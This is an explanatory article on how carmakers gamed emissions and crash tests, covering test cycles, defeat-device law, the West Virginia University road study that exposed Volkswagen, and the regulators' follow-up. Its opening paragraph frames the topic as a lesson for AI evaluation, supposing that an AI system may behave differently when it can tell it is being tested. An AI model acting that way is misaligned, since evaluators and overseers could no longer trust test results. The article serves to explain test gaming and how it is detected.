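# Independent testers who exposed vehicle test gaming, and what they teach about evaluating AI

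## How cars are officially tested and how a test can be gamed

Test gaming means making a product perform better in a test than it does in ordinary use. Carmakers have gamed both emissions tests and crash tests, using methods that range from lawful engineering to fraud, and testers outside government have exposed several cases. Their work also interests people who evaluate artificial intelligence, because an AI system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

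### Certification and type approval

To sell a new car in the United States, a maker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it must certify that the car will meet federal emission limits. Makers do most of the testing themselves, at their own facilities. EPA then audits their data and tests some of the vehicles, according to its *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory*. *How Vehicles Are Tested*, a US government guide for car buyers, reports that EPA confirms about 15 to 20% of the makers' fuel economy results in its own laboratory. Makers usually run their fuel economy tests on pre-production prototypes, so the official figures often come from cars that are never sold to customers.

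Some checking continues after production. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, describes two programmes. Carmakers run the larger one, the In-Use Verification Program. EPA runs a smaller programme of surveillance tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It picks the cars partly at random and partly from complaints and earlier data, and as of 2015 it tested only a few dozen a year.

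European countries use type approval, in which a public authority approves a model before it goes on sale. The approval covers every car built to that design. Yacobucci described the system in 2015 as relying more than the American one on government testing before sale. European emission limits applied only to newly produced cars, and the rules included no monitoring of cars in use.

Neither system caught Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that activated certain emission controls only during a test. The EPA Office of Inspector General reported the American failure in *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), whose subtitle adds that better controls now give reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. The cheating went undetected partly because the layers of checking all used the same kind of test, so a car with software good enough to pass once could pass every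 time. EPA's laboratory runs even used cars through standard cycles on rollers, as EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing* describes.

### Rollers and a fixed schedule of speeds

The rollers are part of a chassis dynamometer. The car's drive wheels turn on them while the car stays in place, and engineers set how hard the rollers are to turn to account for wind resistance and the car's weight. A driver then follows a test cycle, a schedule that fixes the speed for each second. A screen shows the driver the car's speed against the scheduled speed, and a hose on the tailpipe collects the exhaust.

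The diesel cases concern nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that contribute to smog. Diesel engines produce more NOx than petrol engines, but changes that reduce NOx tend to increase soot, and tuning an engine for better fuel economy tends to increase NOx. The EPA nonetheless cut the permitted NOx by more than 90% for model year 2007 and later, and held diesel cars to the same limits as petrol ones. A maker could avoid most of this trade-off by running its emission controls hard during the test and relaxing them elsewhere, which was a motive for much of the gaming described below.

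Three driving cycles matter for the later cases: the FTP-75 (from "Federal Test Procedure"), the US06 and the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) lists their characteristics side by side.

| | FTP-75 | US06 | NEDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in 2014 | United States | United States | European Union |
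| Duration | 1,877 s (about 31 min) | 596 s (about 10 min) | 1,180 s (about 20 min) |
| Distance | 17.8 km (11.0 miles) | 12.9 km (8.0 miles) | 10.9 km (6.8 miles) |
| Average speed | 34 km/h (21 mph) | 78 km/h (48 mph) | 33 km/h (21 mph) |
| Top speed | 91 km/h (57 mph) | 129 km/h (80 mph) | 120 km/h (75 mph) |
| Share of time above 90 km/h | 1.6% | 56.0% | 7.0% |

The FTP-75 is a town drive, and its ancestor was a real route through Los Angeles. It has very little fast driving in it. US regulators added the US06 from model year 2000 because the older cycle represented high speeds and hard acceleration badly, as DieselNet's *Emission Test Cycles* explains. They combined the two with a further cycle, the SC03, which a car runs with its air conditioning on, in a weighted sum:

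supplemental result = 0.35 × FTP + 0.28 × US06 + 0.37 × SC03

So low emissions in town could no longer entirely hide high emissions at speed. The NEDC was the gentlest cycle in the table. One measure of how hard a car has to accelerate, relative positive acceleration, is speed times acceleration, summed over the time the car is speeding up and divided by the distance driven. It averages 0.15 m/s² on the NEDC, against 0.23 on the FTP-75 and 0.52 on the US06.

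All of these test cycles leave out much of real driving. Less than a fifth of each cycle falls between 50 and 90 km/h, but Thompson and colleagues spent 56% of their time in that range on a mountain road near Los Angeles. Real driving also varies from trip to trip, even on the same route. On one highway route, the same team averaged 78 km/h in light traffic and 42 km/h in the opposite direction during the evening rush.

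A fixed driving cycle makes tests repeatable, so two laboratories can compare results and every maker faces the same task. It also lets makers know the task in advance, down to the second. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *EPA dynamometer driving schedules* introduces an appendix that sets out the schedules as lines of speed against time, and EPA offers downloadable text files that give a speed for every second. An engine's computer needs readings such as vehicle speed, engine speed and temperature anyway, so a programmer with the published schedule can have it compare the car's recent speeds with the cycle to detect that the car is on rollers. Other clues include laboratory air that stays between 68 and 86°F and drive wheels that turn for half an hour while nobody steers.

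A fixed test cycle can also distort a car's design even if the car doesn't detect that it is being tested. Engineers who know that the test never exceeds a certain speed also know that extra emission control above that speed won't improve the result.

One way to make a test harder to game is to make it less predictable. According to Thompson and colleagues, by 2014 a European Commission working group favoured two ways of doing this with cars: testing them in the laboratory on randomly generated driving cycles, and testing them on the road with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), which samples a car's exhaust as it drives. US rules already provided for road measurements of heavy-duty vehicles, but not of passenger cars.

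### Crash tests

Crash tests are just as fixed and public, but different bodies set them. The first US federal safety standards, which are a legal minimum, took effect in 1968. In 1978 the government began the New Car Assessment Program, which crashes cars and publishes ratings, now as stars, so that buyers can compare cars that all meet the law. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body funded by insurers, began its own ratings in 1995. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026), the institute's own account, describes their purpose as encouraging designs that go beyond the federal standards and tests.

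Which parts of a car absorb a frontal crash depends on how much of the car's width hits the barrier. In the government's frontal test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 35 mph across its full width. IIHS runs two frontal tests at 40 mph. In the moderate overlap test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier with a crushable face, and in the small overlap test, introduced in 2012, 25% hits a rigid barrier. The main structures that absorb a crash are in the middle half of a car's front end. A full-width impact engages them and puts heavy demands on the belts and airbags, while a small overlap impact largely misses them and drives the force into the front wheel and footwell. A car can therefore do well in the full-width test and badly in the small overlap test even if its manufacturer hasn't gamed either one.

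Unlike software, a car's body can't change between the crash test and the road, so a maker gaming the test would have to do it through where it strengthens the body. IIHS says makers design cars with its tests in mind, and it wants them to. When the institute began side tests in 2003, about one car in five earned a good rating, and nearly all current designs earn one in that original test. In the institute's analysis of real crashes, drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. Some of that difference may come from the drivers, since Schumacher and colleagues found lower belt use in cars with worse ratings, but a difference that large is hard to explain by belt use alone.

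So a test can be intended to make manufacturers build cars that pass it. This becomes a problem when the cars improve only under the tested condition. For example, the institute found that improvements made for its driver-side test did not always carry over to the passenger side.

### Three causes of a gap, and the law on one of them

A car can do better in a test than in use because the test is unrepresentative. This is gaming only if the maker exploits the difference. The US government's side-impact barrier, for example, dates from the early 1980s, when most vehicles on American roads were cars. Its front end sits below the dummies' heads, so it reveals little about head injuries from a collision with a tall SUV.

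Design for the test is lawful engineering aimed only at the tested condition, such as strengthening only the side of the car that the institute crashes. The remaining cause is illegal cheating. In American emissions law, that usually means using a defeat device. EPA has been finding these devices since the 1970s, and Yacobucci lists accusations against Volkswagen and Chrysler as early as 1973.

The legal definition has two parts. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, starts from the "auxiliary emission control device". This is any element of a car's design, software included, that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear in order to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. Such devices are not illegal in themselves. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective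 in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- the official driving cycles substantially include those conditions;
- the car needs the device for protection against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device is only for emergency vehicles, and keeps a fault in the emission controls from robbing them of speed or power on a call.

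The 2011 edition, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *US EPA 86.1803-01 Definitions*, gives the wording that applied when Volkswagen was cheating. It lacks the exception for emergency vehicles but is otherwise much the same. It also has an exception for conditions within the official test cycles, where weakened emissions controls would show up in the test result anyway.

Software that detects the test is the most flagrant case, but a device can meet the definition without detecting a test and without anyone intending to deceive. A program that weakened the emissions controls on every long climb would also qualify, unless the maker could show that this was needed to prevent engine damage.

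### Why the gap alone settles little

Three hypothetical diesel cars, the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar, all use a catalyst and a urea solution to break down NOx in their exhaust. Each emits 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre on the rollers and 0.20 on the same mountain road.

The Alder's maker fitted the largest catalyst the car had room for and runs it at full strength everywhere. Long climbs overwhelm it, but the official cycles contain no long climbs, so the test is unrepresentative. The Birch had room for the same catalyst, but its maker designed for the test by fitting the smallest one that would pass the published cycles. That catalyst also runs at full strength everywhere, and the Birch has no defeat device because no part of the car senses anything in order to turn the controls down. The Cedar has the large catalyst, but its software compares the car's speed with the published schedule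 and cuts the dose of urea when the two diverge, so that owners refill the urea tank less often. None of the exceptions covers this, so the Cedar is illegal.

A tester who drives all three up the mountain with PEMS measures emissions at five times the laboratory figure each time. The tester needs the maker's design records, or at least a look at what would have fitted, to tell the Alder from the Birch. Exposing the Cedar requires access to its software, or further tests that change one condition at a time until the emissions jump.

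A road measurement can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. The car may have a fault, so Thompson and colleagues scanned theirs for fault codes before they started. The equipment and passengers also add weight. With instruments, gas bottles and two people on board, one of their cars weighed 1,855 kg, while certification testing assumes 1,701 kg for it. These problems might explain a gap of 10 or 20%, but neither would plausibly account for a fivefold one.

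A regulator can get around this in ways an outsider cannot. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, EPA may test any vehicle on driving cycles other than the official ones to look for a defeat device. It can also demand the maker's calibrations and a detailed account of the algorithms in the car's computer. If EPA is investigating a design, the maker has to show that the design does not unnecessarily weaken the emission controls outside the test.

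The outside testers lacked those powers, and they were a varied group. A West Virginia University laboratory measured diesel cars' emissions on the road under a contract from the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation. IIHS, which insurers fund, crashes cars and rates them. Commercial emissions testers measure large numbers of models. Consumer magazines and motoring clubs obtain cars and drive them on behalf of their readers and members.

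Three questions apply to each of the testers. The first is who paid for the tests, since a funder may have a stake in the answer. The second is what access the testers had, from the car as sold to the maker's own records, since this limits which of the three causes they could establish. The third is why anyone believed them, since a maker can always respond to a surprising result by first blaming the measurement.

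## On-road measurement: the West Virginia University study

The measurements that led regulators to investigate Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesel cars could be clean. Researchers in Europe had found diesel cars emitting several times the legal limit of NOx on the road, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to convince European lawmakers that low NOx was feasible. It looked for proof in the United States, where the diesel cars it had in mind could emit no more than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile (0.043 g/km), while the Euro 5 standard in Europe allowed 0.18 g/km. European makers were already selling diesels in America that had passed the stricter test. If those cars were also clean on the road, it would be hard to argue that low NOx was impossible in Europe. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the West Virginia University team that did the testing,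 described this plan at a conference after the scandal broke, in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

### The contract and the money

On 7 November 2012, ICCT requested proposals for measuring the everyday emissions of European diesels on sale in the United States. It specified three cars, two that treat their NOx with urea and one that uses a lean NOx trap. Representatives of Horiba, a maker of emissions instruments, contacted the team about the project on 15 November. A week later the team submitted a proposal that included several options and priced the work at about $193,662. ICCT awarded about $69,387, or roughly $23,000 per car.

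The source of ICCT's own money is less clear. *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the council's web page about the study, confirms the contract but doesn't name the council's funders, who might also have had a stake in the result. ICCT had hoped all three cars would test clean, and not all of them did, which suggests its hopes didn't bias the findings. But high emissions could also be useful to an organisation that wants lawmakers to act on them. The better safeguard against bias was that a government laboratory tested two of the same cars.

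The university's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions was also an established diesel laboratory with no obvious reason to discredit diesel. Since the late 1990s it had tested heavy-duty engines in use, and WVU Today, the university's news service, credits it with developing the first mobile on-board system for measuring diesel emissions. In their 2016 slides, Carder and his colleagues call themselves "diesel guys" and blame Volkswagen rather than the diesel engine.

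### Three cars from the ordinary market

The team first planned to work around Morgantown, West Virginia, and in northern Florida, but went to southern California instead to find suitable cars. There it brought in the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, which has a vehicle certification laboratory in El Monte. The original location plan therefore did not include the laboratory comparison that later made the results hard to dismiss.

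Thompson and colleagues called the cars Vehicles A, B and C in their 2014 report. The later slides identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW from different agencies and acquired the Passat from a private owner. This avoided the risk of getting a golden sample, a car specially prepared by its maker that differs from what customers receive. The cars had been driven between 4,710 and 15,226 miles, enough to break in their catalysts but not enough to wear them out.

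The Jetta and the Passat had the same 2.0-litre engine but different NOx treatment. The Passat used selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which treats NOx with urea and a catalyst. The Jetta used a lean NOx trap, which stored NOx while the exhaust contained excess oxygen and regularly needed a short period of fuel-rich exhaust to clear it. The BMW also used SCR, but on a 3.0-litre engine. The team could therefore compare two cars with the same engine and two with the same type of NOx treatment.

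### Five routes and a drive to Seattle

The team laid out five routes in California to cover highway, city and mountain driving. The highway route ran 70 km between Ontario and Los Angeles. The Los Angeles city route was 26 km long and, with minor changes, was the route on which the FTP-75 test cycle was based, so it was the real drive that the cycle should have represented best. The mountain route climbed about 1,000 metres towards Mount Baldy, with a gradient of 5.5 to 6% for 16 km. Of the other two routes, one went through San Diego and one over the hills of San Francisco.

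Only the Passat was driven on all five routes. The Jetta missed the San Francisco route and the BMW missed the San Diego route. The testers repeated most routes at least once, and took turns driving so that one person's style would not determine the results. They made 25 runs in all.

The Passat also went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a drive of 3,968 km that took about 39 hours. It spent more than four-fifths of that time above 90 km/h. The gas analysers worked for only 59% of the distance, mainly because of condensation inside them on cold nights and rain between Seattle and Sacramento.

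### Getting from exhaust gas to grams per kilometre

A PEMS measures the concentration of NOx in the exhaust, and a flow meter at the tailpipe measures how much exhaust is coming out. Multiplying the two gives grams of NOx per second. The team added up the grams over a whole route and divided by the distance, which it took from a satellite positioning receiver. It then compared the result with the legal limit:

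deviation ratio = NOx on the route (g/km) ÷ 0.043 g/km

A car exactly at the limit has a ratio of 1. The ratio is only a point of comparison, because the legal limit applies to the FTP-75 test, which is run on rollers.

A small petrol generator powered the instruments, so running them put no extra load on the car's engine. The team warmed up the instruments for at least an hour each day. It checked the analysers for drift before and after every route and corrected the readings.

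The team made its most useful check in El Monte, where it connected its PEMS to the Passat, with the same flow meter it used on the road, while CARB's laboratory instruments measured the same exhaust. On the FTP-75, the laboratory recorded 0.018 g/km of NOx and the PEMS 0.015. On the European cycle, the NEDC, the laboratory recorded 0.037 and the PEMS 0.035. The PEMS missed the tops of some sharp peaks during acceleration and read slightly low both times, which would make a car look cleaner than it was. The comparison covered only low concentrations of NOx, because the Passat emitted so little in the laboratory, but the team had also calibrated each analyser at ten points across its measuring range before leaving West Virginia.

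### What the cars emitted

The table gives the average NOx for each car and route in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the 0.043 g/km limit in brackets.

| | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mountain | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (9.5) |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not driven |
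| City, San Francisco | not driven | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |
| FTP-75 in CARB's laboratory | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |

Thompson and colleagues reported that on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. They described the BMW as at or below the limit except on the mountain, where it emitted about ten times the limit. This description is slightly generous, because the BMW's averages on the other routes were all a little above the limit. The spread between its two runs in each city implies that one run was just below the limit and the other above it.

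The BMW's emissions were close to the limit everywhere except on the long climb. The Passat's emissions were far above the limit everywhere, and averaged higher in Los Angeles and San Francisco than on the mountain.

On the long drive, the Passat averaged 0.26 g/km of NOx during highway driving. There are two ways to put that number in proportion:

0.26 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 6 times the legal limit

0.26 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 16 times the car's own laboratory result

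The ratio of the Passat's road emissions to its laboratory emissions is larger than the ratio of its road emissions to the legal limit because the car passed its laboratory test easily. Over 1,000 km, a car exactly at the limit emits 43 grams of NOx. The Passat would emit 16 grams at its laboratory rate and 260 grams at its road rate. The comparison with the limit is what matters for air quality, but the comparison with the car's own laboratory result is more useful for detecting test gaming because it doesn't depend on how strict the limit is.

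The Passat's NOx emissions also varied widely around the average of 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.21. They stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control holding 120 km/h, so the car's equipment could control NOx on a real road, at least when the driving was easy.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

The evidence was against a broken car, one of several ordinary explanations a maker could offer for numbers like these. The cars had shown no fault codes, and the Jetta and the Passat then passed the official test in California's laboratory, at 50% and 64% below the limit. A broken catalyst wouldn't have recovered when the car was on rollers. In the road tests, carbon monoxide was also far below its limit in all three cars, and unburnt fuel was mostly well below its own, so the problem with the Volkswagens mainly affected NOx.

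The check against CARB's equipment and the BMW's low readings are both strong evidence against another explanation the maker could offer, that the instruments were wrong. If the PEMS had exaggerated NOx by a factor of ten or twenty, the BMW's readings should have been high too.

Fuel can't explain the gap because both Volkswagens used diesel from the same batch on the California routes and in the laboratory. The extra weight on board can't explain it either, because the BMW carried 533 kg of people and equipment, compared with just over 300 kg in each Volkswagen, and emitted the least NOx of the three.

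Diesel cars periodically clean their soot filters by burning the soot off at about 600°C. NOx tends to rise during the burn, particularly in a car with a lean NOx trap. The team suspected that the trap filled up and let NOx through because it couldn't clear itself while the exhaust had to stay rich in oxygen. Three of the Jetta's eight runs included a filter cleaning. On the highway route, its NOx was 0.81 g/km with the cleaning and 0.41 without it, although the run with the cleaning also went through the evening rush hour. The cleaning inflates the Jetta's averages, but even without it the car emitted more than nine times the limit on that route.

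Harder driving probably does not explain why the Passat emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. CARB also ran the cars in the laboratory on the US06, the fast and aggressive American test cycle. In light traffic, the highway route had almost the same average speed as the US06, about 78 km/h, and much gentler acceleration. Yet the Passat averaged 0.344 g/km of NOx on the highway route, more than 200 times its US06 result of roughly 0.001 g/km, which was about 97% below the limit. Neither figure includes a filter cleaning.

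The rollers don't reproduce hills, so the road could still have demanded more of the engine at the same speed. Thompson and colleagues calculated a measure that takes hills into account, called characteristic power. It adds up the energy that each kilogram of the car needs to gain speed and height, and divides the total by the duration of the drive:

P = (1/T) × Σ [½(vᵢ² − vᵢ₋₁²) + g(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)], counting only the positive terms

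Here v is the speed and h the altitude at each moment, g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the duration. The US06 comes to 4.55 m²/s³, the highway route to 2.57 and the mountain route to 3.93. By this measure, the Passat had handled harder work on the rollers than it met on any of the five routes. The measure leaves out air resistance, and a ten-minute cycle can't imitate a 16 km climb, so it doesn't settle what happened on the mountain, but it does make hard work a poor explanation for the highway result.

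The BMW's results are the reason to reject the possibility that no diesel of the time could have met the limit on these roads. In San Francisco, the BMW averaged 0.053 g/km and the Passat averaged 0.815 g/km, although both cars used SCR. If the team had tested only the two Volkswagens, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the official test was unrepresentative and that any diesel would fail outside it.

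The BMW was an imperfect comparison. It had a bigger engine, and its run on the Los Angeles city route took place on Memorial Day, a public holiday, when traffic averaged 38 km/h instead of 24. Nobody tested it on the rollers, so there is no laboratory result to compare with its road figures. Its tenfold excess on the mountain could mean it resembled the Alder, the imaginary car from the previous section whose large catalyst could not keep up on long climbs, but we can't confirm this from the study.

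### What the study left unproven

After all these eliminations, the likeliest source of the gap was the way the Volkswagens controlled their NOx. The study couldn't show why they controlled it that way. Thompson and colleagues suggested four possible reasons for the difference between the Passat and the BMW:

- the two cars managed their exhaust treatment differently;
- they used different types of catalyst;
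- the Passat's catalyst was too small;
- the Passat injected urea sparingly, so that its owner could refill the tank less often.

Some of these possibilities would be lawful design for the test, and some could amount to a defeat device. The report did not allege cheating. Its US06 result is evidence against the small catalyst, since a catalyst that couldn't handle ordinary highway driving should have struggled on the US06 as well. The illegal software in the Cedar, the imaginary car, was designed to save urea, but the team had no way to see whether the Passat's software did anything similar. They could read only what the car's computer broadcasts through the diagnostic port, such as engine speed, engine load and exhaust temperature. They had access to cars as sold and to a regulator's reference equipment, but not to the engine software or the makers' records.

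The sample was also tiny. With one Jetta and one Passat, the team couldn't show that other cars of the same models behaved the same way, and the report limits its conclusions to the three vehicles tested.

Every run on the five routes began with a warm engine, so the study provides little information about short trips from a cold start. This limitation favours the Volkswagens. Catalysts work badly until they heat up, and in the laboratory the Passat's NOx fell by 92% between the cold first phase of the FTP-75 and the second. The official result includes the cold start, so the gap between it and the road results would have been even larger if both had covered only warm driving.

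The report also did not name the makes. It gave each car's engine size, power and official fuel economy, so a reader who knew the market could probably have identified the cars. WVU Today named Volkswagen in a statement about the study on 24 September 2015, after EPA had publicly accused the company.

The team presented its data at an emissions workshop on 30 March 2014 and delivered the final report on 15 May. Volkswagen did not admit to using a defeat device until September 2015, well over a year after the evidence became public. The evidence held up during that time partly because CARB didn't have to take the university's word for the central finding. It had run the laboratory tests itself, and its staff had fitted a second make of PEMS to the Passat.

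### A second study, of Fiat Chrysler diesels

Members of the team later used a similar approach on Fiat Chrysler vehicles. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested two Jeep Grand Cherokees and three Ram 1500 pickups from model years 2014 and 2015. All five had the same 3.0-litre diesel engine and used SCR. The 2014 report names ICCT as the client on its title page, but the Fiat Chrysler report names no client there or in its summary, so readers can't judge whether whoever paid for it had a stake in the result.

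The new study better separated the effect of driving style from the effect of being on the road. In 2013, the cars had followed official cycles on the rollers but quite different speeds on the California routes. This time the team turned the speeds from a 40 km route around Morgantown into a cycle for the rollers, so the same car could follow nearly the same pattern of speeds in both places. If the extra NOx came from stopping and starting in traffic, it should have appeared on the rollers too.

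The laboratory results suggested that all five vehicles met the emission limit, but most of them emitted much more on the road, even when the pattern of speeds matched the laboratory test. The 2015 Jeep emitted 4 to 8 times the limit in urban and rural driving, and the Rams reached about 25 times the limit on the highway. The comparison wasn't exact, because the laboratory rollers did not simulate the hills around Morgantown, so the engines had less work to do in the laboratory.

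Fiat Chrysler had also recalled some of these vehicles to change their emission controls, so the team measured one Jeep and one Ram before and after the repair. On the Morgantown route with a hot engine, the Jeep's NOx fell from about 15 times the limit to about 2 times. On a second route, a hilly stretch of interstate, it fell only from 18 times the limit to 12. The Ram passed its laboratory tests both before and after the recall, so a regulator could not have told from those tests alone whether the recall had worked. The road tests gave no conclusive evidence that it had improved the Ram.

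The recall changed the engine software, the catalyst and the urea injector together, so the team tried to find out which change mattered. It could not edit the software, but it could replace the whole engine computer. It took older computers and parts from scrapped vehicles and fitted them to the Jeep in different combinations. These are the results on the Morgantown route when the driver restarted the engine after a ten-minute stop:

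| Jeep's software and parts | NOx (g/km) |
|---|---|
| Before the recall | 0.551 |
| Old software and old parts, put back afterwards | 0.433 |
| New software, old parts | 0.263 |
| Old software, new parts | 0.144 |
| After the recall | 0.109 |

Either change alone seems to have reduced NOx a good deal. The second row shows a problem with the method, though. When the team put the old software and parts back, the Jeep should have returned to its original 0.551 g/km, but it emitted about a fifth less. Besch and colleagues noted that Fiat Chrysler had never sold a vehicle with some of these combinations of software and parts, and that transferring settings between computers may have altered the software. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the software or the parts mattered more.

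The researchers were cautious about the cause of the high road emissions. They warned that a vehicle could pass in the laboratory and still have been poorly maintained or tampered with by an earlier owner. It could also have auxiliary emission control devices that the maker had negotiated with regulators, which can be lawful. Even a Ram's road emissions of 25 times the limit therefore did not prove that it had a defeat device.

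## From an unexplained gap to proof: regulators and engine software

The West Virginia University team presented its road measurements on 30 March 2014. Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) on 3 September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device. In the 17 months between, CARB and EPA had to work out which of several possible causes, some lawful and some not, explained the measurements. They used legal powers that outsiders lack, as well as tests that a well-equipped outsider could have run.

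### California's follow-up tests

The first explanations came from Volkswagen, which ran its own tests to reproduce the university's results and for about a year attributed the high emissions to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. Yacobucci writes that the company initially blamed a software problem, which it said a voluntary recall would fix. According to CARB's letter to Volkswagen of 18 September 2015, the company presented its findings and some new software on 2 December 2014, and both agencies agreed to a recall of about 500,000 cars. Eight months after the university presented its results, the regulators were still willing to treat the gap as an honest fault.

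CARB then checked whether the recall had worked. In May 2015 it began testing a repaired 2012 model that used urea, both on the official cycles and on the road with PEMS. The car exceeded the NOx limit on some of the official cycles. On the road, the new software had reduced NOx a little, but emissions were still much higher than CARB expected.

Too many things vary on a road to isolate a cause, so CARB's engineers designed a special test cycle for the rollers. They repeatedly ran the second phase of the FTP-75, about 14 minutes of town driving with a warm engine. The engine had the same work to do each time, so NOx should have stayed roughly level, but it kept rising. The recall software injected more urea just after the start, but not enough to stop the rise, even though the catalyst was hot enough to work.

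The university team's possible explanations for the Passat's emissions included a small catalyst and sparing use of urea. CARB's result favoured the urea explanation. A catalyst too small for town driving should have performed poorly from the first repetition, whereas one that gets too little urea fails gradually as it uses up its stored ammonia. The special cycle also ruled out hills, weather and traffic as causes, but it couldn't show why Volkswagen's software supplied so little urea.

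An independent laboratory with a car and a chassis dynamometer could have run the same test, but it couldn't have made Volkswagen answer for the result. CARB gave the company its data on 8 July 2015 and held a series of technical meetings. It also investigated why the cars' onboard diagnostics, which should warn the driver when emission controls fail, had detected nothing. EPA later wrote in its notice of violation that none of Volkswagen's suggestions explained the results CARB kept getting.

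The agencies' leverage was the certificate of conformity that every new model needs. They made clear that they wouldn't certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions and showed that the new cars didn't have the same problem. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told a CARB official that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. The employee did this against supervisors' instructions, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. Volkswagen formally admitted the difference two weeks after the employee's disclosure.

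On 18 September EPA issued a notice alleging that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 had software that circumvented emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the software affected both methods of NOx treatment, the older trap and the newer urea system, and that EPA and CARB put emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. EPA's notice listed inputs the software used to recognise a test, including steering wheel position, vehicle speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

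Volkswagen also admitted in its plea that it had updated the software in cars already on the road so that it could detect tests more precisely from the steering angle. It had told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. An outside tester could not have learned this by measuring an updated car, so the information could only have come from inside the company.

The admission may not have been necessary to establish a violation. Carmakers have to describe their auxiliary emission control devices when they apply for a US certificate, and Volkswagen hadn't described this one. But without the admission, the agencies would have had to defend an inference from emissions data against a company that had already spent a year offering other explanations.

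Regulators moved much faster on the next case. They now knew what to look for and had tests that the makers couldn't predict, and they got from evidence to an admission within weeks. By 2 November 2015 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) was assessing all light- and medium-duty vehicles for control devices it hadn't approved, as it told the company in *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015). The same day, CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* announced that recent tests had produced evidence of defeat devices in the group's 3-litre diesels, including a Porsche and several Audis. Later that month CARB ordered a recall after Audi officials admitted to three undisclosed devices, as it reported in *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan*.

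### The European laboratory that measured the gap first

A government laboratory in Europe had found high NOx on the road years before the American study. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's own scientific service, began on-road testing in 2007, according to Szegedi (2024), in *Independence and transparency of EU expert bodies in the automobile sector*. In 2011 Martin Weiss and colleagues at the JRC published PEMS measurements of 12 petrol and diesel cars. The diesels averaged 0.93 g/km of NOx. Those that met Euro 5, then the newest standard, averaged 0.62 g/km:

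0.62 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3.4 times the Euro 5 limit

The diesels emitted two to four times their limits over whole routes and up to 14 times over individual stretches. The petrol cars generally stayed within theirs.

Much of the difference between a factor of three or four and the Jetta's 35 comes from the limits, since Europe allowed about four times as much NOx as the United States. In grams per kilometre, the JRC's Euro 5 diesels emitted about as much NOx as the American Passat, which had averaged between 0.34 and 0.82 g/km on its five routes.

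The Commission had published evidence from its own laboratory, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), three years earlier, on more cars than West Virginia tested. Another JRC report in 2013 mentioned the possible use of defeat devices. After the scandal, the European Parliament set up an inquiry, which reported in 2017. According to Szegedi's summary, it found that the Commission did no further technical or legal research, didn't ask the JRC to do any, and didn't request information or action from the member states.

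Part of the reason is that the JRC could measure cars but had no authority over their makers. National authorities granted type approval, and a maker could choose which one to use. These authorities relied heavily on tests run in the makers' own laboratories and supervised by "technical services", which are private or semi-public testing companies. Some of these companies also sold makers advice on how to get approval, which Szegedi calls an apparent conflict of interest. The national authority then only validated the procedure. Nobody in this chain had both an unexplained result and the power to refuse the next certificate, as CARB did.

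The evidence of cheating was also weaker. The JRC's results included no equivalent of the clean BMW, so an unrepresentative test could explain them, and the Commission was already working on a better one. Exceeding the limit on the road was also not illegal in itself. High road emissions were a reason to look for a defeat device, but until September 2015 no European authority investigated thoroughly enough to prove that one existed.

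From 2017, European approval included road tests with portable emissions measurement systems (PEMS), and a new laboratory cycle replaced the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) gained more laboratory capacity and a role in checking cars already on the market. Proposals for a European road transport agency failed, so approval still rests mainly with the member states.

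Szegedi also credits the West Virginia students with revealing that software could detect the laboratory test, but finding the software required someone to question the company or read the code.

### Reading the engine's code

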